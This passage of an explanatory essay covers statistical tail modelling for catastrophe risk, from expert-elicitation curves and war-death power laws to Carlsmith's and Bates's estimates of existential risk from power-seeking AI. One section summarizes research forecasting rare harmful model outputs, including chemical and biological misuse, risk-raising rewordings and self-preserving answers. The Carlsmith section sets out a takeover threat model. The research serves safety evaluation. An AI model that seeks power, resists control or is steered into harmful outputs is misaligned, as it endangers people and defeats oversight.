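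Another option is to mix distributions when the expert has two kinds of disaster in mind. Suppose the expert thinks the lognormal describes accidents, and adds a 1-in-1,000 chance that the disaster kills everyone. That chance adds 8 million expected deaths, more than the whole lognormal contributes, but moves the 95th percentile only from 10 million to 10.3 million. Commenters in the forum discussion *What’s a good probability distribution family to use for AGI timelines?* make similar suggestions for the date at which AI matches humans. One calls the lognormal a good first guess but considers its tails too small at both ends, and proposes the log-logistic, among others. Another favors a mixture of lognormals. For deaths, a mixture lets the expert discuss the 1-in-1,000 chance directly instead of accepting the chance implied by a fitted curve.

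### The overshoot rule in Cooke's method

Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, is a widely used way to combine experts' judgements, weighting each expert by how well they answer test questions. It spreads probability evenly between each pair of neighboring percentiles an expert gives, rather than fitting a parametric family of distributions. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains that a parametric curve adds information the expert may not agree with. TU Delft's *How to construct experts' distributions* calls the evenly spread distribution minimally informative, because every value between two neighboring percentiles is equally likely.

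That reasoning doesn't determine where the distribution ends above the 95th percentile, so the method extends the range by a fraction k, called the overshoot. If L is the lowest 5th percentile on the panel and U the highest 95th percentile, every expert's distribution runs from L − k(U − L) to U + k(U − L), usually with k = 10%. In the disaster example with a single expert, the top 5% of the probability lies between 10 and 11 million deaths. The bottom 5% would extend to about minus one million, so the analyst has to cut it off at zero, which gives a mean of 2.8 million. When answers span many orders of magnitude, practitioners use a logarithmic scale. With the same 10% overshoot on that scale, the distribution ends at 25 million deaths and the mean is 1.8 million.

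The rule also makes one expert's tail depend on the other experts' answers. Suppose a second expert joins the panel and gives a 95th percentile of one billion. On the ordinary scale, the first expert's distribution now extends to 1.1 billion, and its mean rises from 2.8 million to 30 million, even though the first expert's answers haven't changed. Hanea and Nane note that an analyst can fix the range in advance for some questions, such as 0 to 100 for percentages, but for deaths from AI the analyst would have to decide how bad the worst case is.

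All the curves in the table below match the expert's three answers.

| Curve | Tail above 10 million deaths | Expected deaths, with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | Ends at 17 million | 1.6 million |
| Cooke's method, logarithmic scale | Ends at 25 million | 1.8 million |
| Cooke's method, ordinary scale | Ends at 11 million | 2.8 million |
| Lognormal | Heavy, with a finite mean | 4.7 million |
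| Log-logistic | Power law, exponent 0.64 | 16 million |
| Log-Laplace | Power law, exponent 0.5 | 28 million |
| Log-Cauchy | Slower than any power law | 180 million |

### Software defaults

Many people who estimate AI risks never choose a distribution family, because their software sets one by default. In Squiggle, a programming language for estimates, a user can type "1000 to 10000000". Squiggle's *Dist* defines "to" as shorthand for a lognormal with those numbers as its 5th and 95th percentiles. According to an older version of the documentation, Squiggle uses a lognormal because people commonly use lognormals in practice. This default is sensible for estimating the cost of a project, but for a catastrophe it determines most of the answer before the user has thought about the tail.

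Guesstimate, a spreadsheet for uncertain quantities, can fit a normal, lognormal or uniform distribution to a range. Its *Input Types* explains that the normal and lognormal options treat the range as the middle 90% of the distribution, while the uniform option treats it as containing every possible value, which leaves no tail. For a range of 1,000 to 10 million deaths, all three means happen to be about 5 million, so a user who compared only the means would wrongly conclude that the choice hardly matters. The median is 5 million for the normal and uniform but 100,000 for the lognormal, and only the lognormal allows any real chance of a billion deaths.

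The uniform and lognormal means no longer agree if the range changes. Suppose the expert decides that the mildest disasters would kill 10 people rather than 1,000, and leaves the top at 10 million. The uniform mean stays at 5 million. The lognormal's median falls from 100,000 to 10,000, but its capped mean rises from 4.7 million to 16 million, because lowering the bottom of the range widens the whole curve and makes the upper tail heavier. Under the lognormal, a more optimistic view of small disasters therefore more than triples the expected deaths. Anyone who enters only the two ends of a range should check the median and 99th percentile of the fitted distribution.

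The method of cutting off the tail also matters. When a distribution is stored as random samples, Squiggle's truncation function discards the samples outside the limits. With the log-Laplace, discarding outcomes above 8 billion deaths, rather than counting them as 8 billion, removes the 0.18% chance that everyone dies and halves the mean from 28 million to 14 million. An analyst who wants to include extinction should replace those samples with 8 billion.

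Random sampling adds noise. Guesstimate's *Distributions* gives 5,000 as the number of samples for a distribution with fixed parameters. In the lognormal fit, losses above one billion account for about a quarter of the expected deaths, but a run of 5,000 draws includes only two or three such losses on average, and about one run in twelve includes none. In the log-Laplace fit, each draw that reaches the cap adds 1.6 million to the estimated mean, and one run could easily have 6 such draws and the next 12. The formulas above avoid this noise.

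### Three answers and two parameters

The normal, lognormal, gamma and beta each have two parameters, so in general they can match two answers and not three. The disaster example hides the difficulty, because its median lies exactly where a lognormal needs it. Suppose the expert had given a median of 1 million with the same ends. A lognormal can then match any two of the three answers:

| Answers matched | Expected deaths, with the cap |
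|---|---|
| Median and 95th percentile | 2.7 million |
| 5th and 95th percentiles | 4.7 million |
| 5th percentile and median | 260 million |

The last fit puts the 95th percentile at one billion deaths, a hundred times the expert's figure. Analytica's *Log-normal distribution* gives a formula for the first fit, which uses the median and an upper percentile and ignores the bottom of the range. The first fit is usually the best of the three for estimating expected deaths, though it still extrapolates above 10 million.

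More often, analysts choose the curve that comes closest to all the expert's answers, by minimizing the squared differences between the expert's probabilities and the curve's. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) describes this as standard across the literature. The fitted curve can be badly wrong near the ends of the range, as a reanalysis of AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers showed.

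The survey asked when AI would reach various milestones. For each milestone, a respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and a gamma distribution was fitted to them by minimizing squared error. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) found that the typical fit was acceptable but many others were poor. When the gamma couldn't match all three points, it often matched two and missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point.

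One respondent thought a milestone 90% likely within 150 years, and the fitted curve made it 99.98% likely. The odds had gone from 9 to 1 to about 7,000 to 1, a ratio of 777. By squared error this is a small mistake, no worse than turning 50% into 60%. Adamczewski recommends log loss instead:

loss = −Σ [p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)],

where p is the respondent's probability and q the fitted one. Measured by how far each mistake raises the log loss above its minimum, the 777-fold error is about 27 times as serious as turning 50% into 60%. Adamczewski's log-loss fits no longer ignored the end points. A gamma still can't pass through three arbitrary points, however, so Adamczewski also used flexible curves that can.

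A later survey, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), likewise rejects the gamma for having too few parameters, and tries a metalog first. It removes forecasts of the year 9999 or later before fitting any distribution. Some respondents presumably meant "never" by such dates, so removing them is also a decision about the tail.

### Why the middle is robust when the tail is not

After all these corrections, Adamczewski's combined curve for the whole group hardly changed. Replacing squared error with log loss made almost no difference, and the same was true of replacing the gamma with a flexible curve, a Weibull or a generalized gamma. The method of combining respondents' answers mattered much more. In the question about automating every occupation, most respondents gave very low probabilities for 2040 and 2060 and a minority gave high ones, so the mean was far above the median. For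 later years, the mean was below the median.

The published curves, which used means, reached a 20% probability in 2031 and 80% in 2110 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. For the automation of every occupation, the years were 2051 and 2843. Adamczewski merged the two questions, used medians, and got 2048 for 20% and 2103 for 80%, but had very low confidence that the median was an improvement on the mean. The respondents answered in 2023, so the dates are no longer current, but the comparison of fitting methods is still useful.

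Adamczewski did not fully understand why such visible errors in the individual fits had so little effect, but suggested that most of the fits were good enough. Averaging probabilities also limits the effect of a bad fit. If a respondent gives 10% for 2040 and 50% for 2060, any curve through both points must give 2050 a probability between 10% and 50%. Even a terrible fit can change one respondent's probability by at most 100 percentage points, which moves the average of a thousand people by a tenth of a point, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

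Expected deaths lack this protection because no second answer limits the curve above the 95th percentile, and the calculation multiplies each probability there by an ever larger loss. The survey itself shows how an average with no upper limit can be distorted. Asked how many years it would take until the automation of every occupation was 50% likely, the median respondent said 70. The mean answer was 784,000 years because a few people entered enormous numbers. Adamczewski therefore rejected the mean of the years as a way to combine forecasts. An analyst calculating expected deaths cannot use the median instead, because the decision depends on the mean.

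It would also take many AI disasters to learn which tail is right. Suppose the disasters follow the log-Laplace but the analyst uses the lognormal. Ignoring the cap, each disaster would on average multiply the odds in favor of the log-Laplace by only about 1.075. Starting from even odds, reaching 20 to 1 would take around 40 disasters, even though the two curves' expected deaths differ by a factor of six.

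## Estimating the tail from data

For some hazards, the record is long enough that analysts can use data instead of judgement. *Global time-size distribution of volcanic eruptions on Earth* (Papale, 2018) used databases that go back more than two million years and include eruptions large enough to affect all of civilization. For most hazards, the recorded events are much smaller than the ones that matter, so analysts have to extrapolate. The US Geological Survey (USGS) defends extrapolation on the grounds that deaths in earthquakes and other natural disasters follow power laws, so the rate of small disasters gives a direct estimate of the probability of a rare catastrophe.

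Extrapolating a power law from past disasters to larger ones assumes that large disasters come from the same process as small ones, and that the power law continues past the largest event on record. According to *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018), a power law typically holds only over a limited range, usually because the size of the system limits the largest events. A wildfire, for example, stops at the edge of the forest.

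### Estimating a tail exponent

Suppose k observations exceed a threshold u, and the tail above u is a Pareto. The standard estimate of its exponent is

α = k / [ln(x₁/u) + ln(x₂/u) + … + ln(xₖ/u)],

with a standard error of about α/√k. Take five invented disasters that killed 12, 15, 20, 40 and 160 million people, and a threshold of 10 million. The logarithms add up to 5.44, so α = 5/5.44 = 0.92, and the mean is infinite without a cap. Without the worst disaster, α = 4/2.67 = 1.50 and the mean is finite. The standard error of the first estimate is 0.41, so five disasters cannot show which side of 1 the exponent is on. Estimating an exponent near 1 to within 0.1 takes about 400 observations above the threshold.

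The analyst also has to choose the threshold. A low threshold includes more data, but some of it may come from a range where the power law does not hold, while a high threshold leaves few observations.

A Pareto tail is a straight line on logarithmic axes. A lognormal tail bends downward, so gradually that a short stretch of it looks straight. Suppose the data are lognormal, and an analyst compares the true lognormal with the best-fitting Pareto on the largest tenth of the observations. Each of those observations multiplies the odds in favor of the lognormal by about 1.011 on average. Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 takes about 260 such observations, which requires a record of about 2,600 events.

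Real data sets show the same difficulty. Language Log's *One law to rule them all?* quotes a researcher who helped develop the standard tests for power laws. The researcher's team could reject the power law in seven data sets and the lognormal in only one, and found good evidence for a power law only for word frequencies.

### Conflict deaths since 1400

In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024), Vasco Grilo tried to estimate the chance of extinction from the record of past conflicts. The data are annual deaths of soldiers and civilians from 1400 to 2000, as a share of the world's population, taken from Peter Brecke's Conflict Catalog, which misses most early deaths. Brecke offered Grilo a correction but called it "not much better than a wild-assed guess". Based on this correction, Grilo assumed that the catalog contains 4% of the deaths in 1400, 10% in 1700 and 90% in 1900, and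 scaled up the figures to match. This moved the worst years from the two world wars to the first half of the 17th century, the time of the Thirty Years' War. In the corrected data, conflicts killed 0.99% of humanity in the worst year and 0.09% in the average year.

Grilo first fit 111 families of distributions to the worst tenth of the years. The median annual probability of extinction across the fits was zero, the mean was 0.6%, and the 95th percentile was about 5%. At 5% a year, humanity would have had about a 4-in-100-trillion chance of surviving those six centuries, so Grilo dismissed the highest estimates as unrealistic.

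The name of a distribution family is a poor guide to the curve the software fitted. The fitted "Pareto" gives a probability of extinction that rounds to zero. Its probability falls by a factor of about 50 trillion between losses of 1% and 10% of humanity, and a plain power law would need an implausibly large exponent to fall that fast. The software's Pareto has an extra parameter that shifts the curve sideways, so it can resemble a thin-tailed distribution.

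Grilo put more weight on a simpler method, which fits a straight line on logarithmic axes to only the worst years, then repeats the fit with fewer and fewer of them. Each exponent in the table is for a line that runs from the lowest loss included to a loss of 100%, and the expected deaths are calculated for a population of 8 billion.

| Years in the fit | Lowest loss included | Approximate tail exponent | Annual probability of extinction | Expected deaths a year from extinction |
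|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 48% | 0.034% | 1.0 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 million |
| Worst 22% | 0.1% | 1.4 | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Worst 5% (32 years) | 0.6% | 4.4 | 1 in 110 billion | 0.07 |

Grilo prefers the last row because the points farthest into the tail should be the most informative about extinction, and because a tail must eventually fall faster if deaths cannot exceed the population.

That row is much less certain than it looks. The 32 years cover losses from about 0.6% to 0.99%, less than a factor of two, and the line extends a further factor of 100 beyond them. The Thirty Years' War lasted from 1618 to 1648, so most of the points may describe one war, and the correction for that period multiplies recorded deaths by more than ten. Even if the 32 years were independent, the exponent of 4.4 would have a standard error of about 0.8. Moving the exponent two standard errors either way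 gives annual probabilities from about 3 in 100 million to 3 in a quadrillion. The limit on deaths does not help much, because it shows that the tail ends at 100% of the population but not that it starts to bend at 0.1%.

Aaron Clauset, who studies the statistics of war, raised a related objection to *Can a war cause human extinction?*, Grilo's earlier analysis of battle deaths from 1816 to 2014. The largest events are the most subject to chance, and even data from a true power law often appear to bend downward at the end. Grilo accepted that this calls for a smaller adjustment, but still took the bend as evidence of a thinner tail.

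### The higher estimates

Grilo was answering Stephen Clare, who had put the chance of an extinction-level war this century at about 1%, or 1 in 8,000 a year. Clare relied on the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, who fitted a power law to battle deaths per war. Mershon Center's *What's preventing next world war?* reports Braumoeller's result that a conflict with more than 1,000 battle deaths has about a 2% chance of becoming as deadly to combatants as the First World War. The same curve gives a 3-in-10,000 chance of 8 billion battle deaths. With one new war every two years, that comes to about 1.2% by 2100, as Clare and Rani Martin calculate in *How bad could a war get?*

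Martin found seven works that fit a power law to battle deaths, with exponents from 1.35 to 1.74. These are exponents of the probability density. Subtracting 1 gives the tail exponents used here, 0.35 to 0.74, which imply an infinite mean unless deaths are capped. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) also finds that a power law is largely correct for wars. But only two of the works Martin reviewed tested other distributions, and both found that the alternatives fit well too.

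A fitted exponent is easier to judge when converted to a conditional probability. If war deaths follow a Pareto distribution with exponent α, a war that has killed 10% of humanity has a 10^(−α) probability of killing everyone. That is 25% for an exponent of 0.6, 10% for 1, and 1 in 25,000 for 4.4. Among the distributions Grilo fitted to battle deaths, those that matched Clare's annual risk implied a probability of 14.8% or more. Grilo thought that was far too high. Clare found it high but "perhaps not ludicrously high", and conceded that the original estimate might be about ten times too large.

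They also disagreed about how to summarize the fits. The worst tenth of the years in the battle-death data comprises only about 20 years, and 102 fitted distributions matched those years almost perfectly. Their annual probabilities of extinction ranged from zero to 15.7%. Across the best 100 fits, the median was 6 in 100 trillion and the mean was 0.13%. With 8 billion people alive, the median implies 0.0005 expected deaths a year and the mean implies 11 million. Ryan Greenblatt, a commenter, argued that analysts should average the models if the data barely favor one over another. Grilo objected that a single outlying model can then raise the answer by many orders of magnitude. Poor models deserve less weight, but an expected value still depends on the mean across models.

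Grilo calls the risk of an extinction-level war a crucial consideration for choosing which causes to prioritize. If conflict killed the same share of the population each year as it has on average since 1400, it would kill about 7 million people a year today. The risk of extinction adds 1 million expected deaths a year under Clare's estimate and almost none under Grilo's, so a funder who counts only the people killed would rank ordinary conflict above extinction either way. If the funder counts extinction as ten times as bad as the deaths alone, extinction ranks above ordinary conflict under Clare's estimate and far below it under Grilo's. This difference in ranking comes entirely from the choice of which years to fit.

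### When the largest events come from a different process

Greenblatt also suggested applying Grilo's method to deaths from asteroid impacts over the past 200 years. The method would make an impact that kills a billion people look practically impossible, because no large asteroid happened to hit in that time. Astronomers know from other data that the risk is higher than that. Grilo replied that the war record comes much closer to extinction. To kill everyone, annual deaths would have to be about 300 times higher than in the worst year for war, compared with at least 10 million times higher than in the worst year for asteroids.

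Clare's version of the objection is harder to answer. It holds that wars in 1850 and 1940 did not come from the same distribution, because machine guns, bombs and globalization made the Second World War possible, and that nuclear and biological weapons may have changed the distribution again. Clare and Martin doubt that any 19th-century war could have grown large enough to threaten all of humanity, but they see no such technological limit now. Grilo points out that weapons also improved between 1400 and 2000, yet the share of people killed shows no obvious upward trend over that period.

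Clauset said Grilo's calculations "are fun, but they are not science". A small chance that a new process now determines the risk can outweigh the estimate from the fitted tail. Suppose an analyst thinks it 99% likely that Grilo's annual risk of 1 in 110 billion is right, and 1% likely that modern weapons have raised it to 1 in 10,000. The average is about 1 in a million, roughly 100,000 times Grilo's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the historical record no longer applies.

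Another commenter asked whether the same method would show that AI cannot cause extinction, since machines have killed only a tiny share of humanity in traffic and factory accidents. Grilo agreed that this conclusion would be a mistake, because advanced AI resembles a new species more than a car, and does not think an astronomically low estimate of extinction risk from AI makes sense.

### Forecasting rare behavior of AI models

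Researchers can collect large data sets on how AI models behave, and some analyze them with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. A developer may test a model on a thousand prompts and then release it to users who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, uses the small test to forecast how bad the worst of those billions of prompts will be.

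For each prompt, they measure the probability p that the model gives a certain harmful output. A prompt that the model refuses almost every time still has some small p. They convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts above each score, and extend the line. If p(n) is the level that one prompt in n exceeds, the line implies

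−ln p(n) = C / n^b,

where C and b come from the fit. Suppose p(100) is 2 in a billion and p(1,000) is 1 in 22,000. Then −ln p has fallen from 20 to 10. It should halve again with each further tenfold increase, which gives 0.7% for 10,000 prompts and 8% for 100,000. A harmful output that looked practically impossible in the test becomes likely to appear after release.

The main experiment covered 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 prompts for each, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they fitted a lognormal to −ln p. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

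| Quantity forecast | Extreme value method | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, though 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten. The extreme value method underestimated that risk 34% of the time, and the lognormal did so 72% of the time. The researchers fitted the lognormal to all the test prompts but the straight line only to the top ten, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tail.

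They also tested whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under 100,000 sets of background instructions. In this test, the forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the lognormal.

Most of the misuse forecasts are for one exact sentence, such as a particular recipe for chlorine gas, but a model can give the same information in many other words. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of any harmful answer. The method samples from a version of the model altered to be less safe, then reweights the answers to match the original model's probabilities. This takes a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as querying the original model.

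They also found that rewording a question can greatly change the risk. For one harmful question, Phi-4 had a 5-in-a-trillion chance of giving a harmful answer, and a harmless-looking rewording raised it to 1 in 700. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded questions to predict the worst case among the rest, and the predictions were accurate. This was an easier test than forecasting a real release, because the second set was only about twice as large as the first and they split the rewordings at random.

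Jones and colleagues likewise assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers, and their larger sets are at most a thousand times the size of the test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that when the test lacks a rare kind of prompt, the line describes only the ordinary prompts and the forecast is too low. For example, if one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, but ten billion prompts from users will contain about a hundred.

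Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from a collection of real chatbot conversations and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, in one example by a factor of about 60.

Since no forecaster can infer the missing prompts from common ones, one proposal is to train the model so that its rare failures fall on the forecast line. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the forecast's squared error about 60-fold. When the model was trained for predictability alone, without a safeguard against raising the risk, the forecast improved but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

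### A model of threshold crossing

Where data are lacking, an analyst can try to derive the tail from a theory of how the catastrophe happens. Perrier does this with a single control parameter c that varies at random. It might stand for the computing power used in training or the strength of attacks on the system. Below a threshold c₀ the system stays in a safe state and the loss is zero. Above it, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a new state x. In the simplest case, called a fold, x grows with the square root of c − c₀. If the loss is x^p, then

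P(loss > y) = P(c > c₀ + K y^(2/p)),

where K is a constant.

Perrier concludes that the loss has a Pareto-like tail, but the jump produces one only if c also has a suitable tail. If c follows a Pareto distribution with exponent a, the loss follows one with exponent 2a/p. If c follows a normal distribution, the probability of a loss above y falls roughly like exp(−y^(4/p)), up to a constant in the exponent, and the tail is heavy only if p is greater than 4.

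Perrier's theorem also assumes that the extra distance beyond the threshold shrinks to zero as losses grow, which would make an extreme loss about as likely as crossing the threshold. In the fold, that distance is K y^(2/p), which grows with losses, so extreme losses are less likely than crossings. The chance of crossing is still an upper limit on the chance of any loss, so c would be worth monitoring if we knew what it was and where the threshold lay. Perrier specifies neither and uses no data.

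### No record of the catastrophe itself

The absence of a catastrophe is also evidence, though weak. Six centuries without extinction by war rule out, at 95% confidence, an annual probability above 0.5%. They cannot settle the dispute between Clare and Grilo, because at an annual probability of 1 in 8,000, humanity would still have had a 93% chance of surviving that long. Four years without an AI catastrophe rule out only annual probabilities above 53%, and AI systems have changed greatly in that time. For extinction, even these limits are too strict, since nobody would be left to record it. Grilo replies that there have been no near-extinctions, which would have left survivors to record them.

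The forecasts of model behavior are based on real observations, but of harmful outputs rather than deaths. For a poison recipe to kill anyone, someone has to make the poison, release it and evade the people trying to stop them. An analyst estimating expected deaths still has to use judgement to estimate the probability of each step.

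## Combining uncertain steps and disagreeing forecasters

A forecaster who cannot estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe may still be able to estimate the probability of each step that leads to it. The analyst then has to multiply these probabilities and, if several people answered, combine their answers. The method of combining answers mattered more than the choice of curve in the timeline forecasts, and it matters at least as much here. The answers of one group of 42 people give a risk from 1.6% to 23%, depending on the method.

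### Carlsmith's six steps

The probability that several things all happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on:

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) used this rule to estimate the chance that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures open to humanity.

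| Step, given all the earlier ones | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that beat the best humans at powerful tasks, make plans, and understand what gaining power would do for them | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
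| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power to them | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 5.1%. Carlsmith raised this estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. An analyst who counts deaths cannot simply multiply either figure by 8 billion, because people can lose power without dying.

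Small changes to the steps' probabilities compound. If each of the first five were ten percentage points higher and the last step were certain, the product would be 12.7%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every step, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

Carlsmith also warns that a chain can mislead. People may fail to imagine that the earlier steps have happened, and so treat the steps as less connected than they are. They may also be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, in which case adding steps lowers the overall probability. A forecaster who never goes above 80% on a step gives any six-step story at most about a 26% chance, whether it describes AI taking over or humanity keeping control.

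The catastrophe could also happen without all six steps, for example if someone builds a dangerous system out of curiosity even though the incentives are weak. Carlsmith therefore treats the product as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two. Using fewer steps can hide how many things have to go wrong, so it is not clearly better. A three-step version gives 65% × 35% × 20%, or 4.6%, which is close to the six-step result. This agreement is weak evidence because Carlsmith was by then used to thinking in the original six steps.

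### Bates's simulated chains

The best-known attempt to include uncertainty in this chain is *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) by Alex Bates, a health economist. He wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that offered prizes for essays that changed its view of AI risk. The paper's headline estimate is a 1.6% chance of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI if someone invents human-level AI. The Future Fund's own estimate was about 15%, and it had said that 3% would be low enough to change its direction.

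The headline is a geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are o = p/(1 − p), so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. For n estimates,

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n),

and the analyst turns the result back into a probability. The arithmetic mean of probabilities is the plain average.

Bates surveyed 42 readers of three websites where people discuss AI risk, of whom 14 considered themselves at least marginally expert. Bates based the questions on Carlsmith's chain but assumed that human-level AI exists, dropped the 2070 deadline and excluded disasters that someone causes on purpose. The table gives the geometric mean of odds for each question, converted to a probability.

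| Step, given all the earlier ones | All 42 | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use such AI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build at first | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AI gets the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
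| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Overall risk, asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Bates then simulated 5,000 chains. For each one, the program picked a respondent at random, separately for each of the six questions, and multiplied the six answers. About half the chains had a risk below 3%, and around 5% had a risk of 50% or more. The geometric mean of odds across all the chains was 1.6%.

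Low answers have a large effect because later steps cannot make up for them. Four draws of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth draw of 100% leaves the product unchanged. Only 10 of the 42 respondents gave any answer below 10%, and they gave 19 such answers in total. When the program mixes everyone's answers, about 38% of the chains contain at least one of them.

The headline figure therefore depends on the lower tail of the answers. When Bates excluded the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

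Bates also had to change some answers before starting, because 0% and 100% have no usable odds. Each 0% became 1% and each 100% became 99%, so a person who answered 99.9% was counted as more certain than one who answered 100%. These replacement values are a tail assumption. If one person answered 0% to one question, replacing it with 0.01% instead of 1% would lower the headline estimate by about a tenth. Doing the same for six such answers would nearly halve the estimate, and leaving a single 0% unchanged would make it zero. The arithmetic mean would hardly move in any of these cases.

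### Steps that move together

Suppose a catastrophe takes two steps, and the analyst thinks each has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with equal chance. If the two are independent, the four equally likely products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, and their mean is 25%. If the steps move together, so that both are 10% or both are 90%, the products are 1% and 81% and the mean is 41%. If one is always high when the other is low, the product is always 9%. In general,

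E[p₁p₂] = E[p₁] × E[p₂] + Cov(p₁, p₂),

where the covariance is positive if the two probabilities tend to be high in the same cases. Here it is 0.16 when they move together.

The geometric mean of odds gives 12.5% when the steps are independent and 17% when they move together. A measure worth adopting only above a 30% risk would meet that threshold only if we use the arithmetic mean and the steps move together.

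Steps in an AI catastrophe could easily share a cause. If controlling what an AI system aims at is very hard, more deployed systems will seek power, and people will find it harder to correct them. An analyst can account for this without a simulation by estimating each step's probability given that the earlier steps have happened. In the example, the first step has an overall probability of 50%. Once it has happened, the analyst should be 90% sure of being in the case where both steps are likely, so the second step has a probability of 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%. The probability of both steps is therefore 50% × 82% = 41%. A forecaster who forgets to update uses 50% for the second step too and gets 25%. This is the first mistake Carlsmith warns about, and it makes the risk look too low whenever the steps share a cause.

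One reader illustrated the effect on Bates's method with two imaginary forecasters. One gives each of six steps a 10% probability and the other gives each 99%, so their totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If the analyst instead draws each step's probability from either forecaster at random, the average falls to 2.6%, because most chains then mix estimates from two people who disagree on every step.

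Figures that Bates gave in the essay and in replies to readers show how much this matters in the real survey.

| Method | Risk |
|---|---|
| Mix answers from different people, geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| Mix answers from different people, arithmetic mean | 9.7% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
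| Geometric mean of odds for each question, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Ask for the overall risk directly, geometric mean of odds | 23.2% |

Keeping each person's answers together raises the arithmetic mean from 9.7% to 17.3%. Bates accepted that assuming independence might have roughly halved the result, but thought this tolerable when people disagree by orders of magnitude. The higher figure could also be wrong. Respondents may give consistently high or low answers because they have noticed something that affects every step, or only because they are generally optimistic or pessimistic. The survey data can't distinguish these explanations, so an analyst should run the calculation with and without assuming independence.

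The table also undermines Bates's explanation that the difference between 1.6% and 18.7% comes from uncertainty people overlook when they multiply single numbers. Uncertainty about independent steps does not lower the mean, because the mean of the product is the product of the means. Bates confirmed this by averaging the answers to each question arithmetically and multiplying the averages, which again gave 9.7%.

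The 18.7% is higher only because it uses the geometric mean of odds for each question, which exceeds the arithmetic mean when most answers are high. For example, the arithmetic mean of 50%, 99% and 99.99% is 83%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 99%. When most of the numbers are very low, as in the simulated chains, the geometric mean of odds falls below the arithmetic mean.

### Averaging over one's own uncertainty

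Bates took the simulation method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who in 2018 applied it to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilizations when plausible estimates imply many. If a coin toss decided whether the universe would contain 10 billion other civilizations or none, the average would be 5 billion, but seeing none would not be surprising. The average is misleading in this case because the question is whether the number is zero.

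Howard argued about nuclear power plants that only the mean of an uncertain probability matters for a single decision about a fixed loss. His argument applies to the AI calculation because the uncertain quantity there is already a probability.

Another reader proposed a bet that tests the two averages. The player tosses a fair coin and a second coin, which is equally likely to be one that lands heads 2% of the time or one that lands heads 98% of the time. The player wins $80 if both coins land heads and loses $20 otherwise. The chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%. The arithmetic mean is 25%, so the bet gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives 9%, which implies an average loss of $11. Someone who played a thousand times, with a fresh second coin each time, would win about 250 games and gain about $5,000 overall.

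The same reasoning rules out 1.6% as the overall risk in Bates's simulation. In 7.6% of the chains, the risk was above 35%, so the mean would be at least 2.7% even if the risk in all the others were zero. If the chains represent what the analyst believes, the number to use in an expected-value calculation is 9.7%.

Bates replied that both averages are only summaries, that there is a reasonable case for either, and that the essay's real subject is the distribution. This is fair when the aim is to describe the distribution, since 1.6% is a better figure than 9.7% for showing that most of the chains have a low risk. But a calculation that multiplies a risk by a loss needs one particular average.

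### Pooling different people

Combining forecasts is a different problem, because each person's answer is evidence about what the analyst should believe. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of two experts who say 10% and 1%. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 3.2%. If exactly one expert is right and the analyst has no idea which, the answer is 5.5%, by the same reasoning as with the coins.

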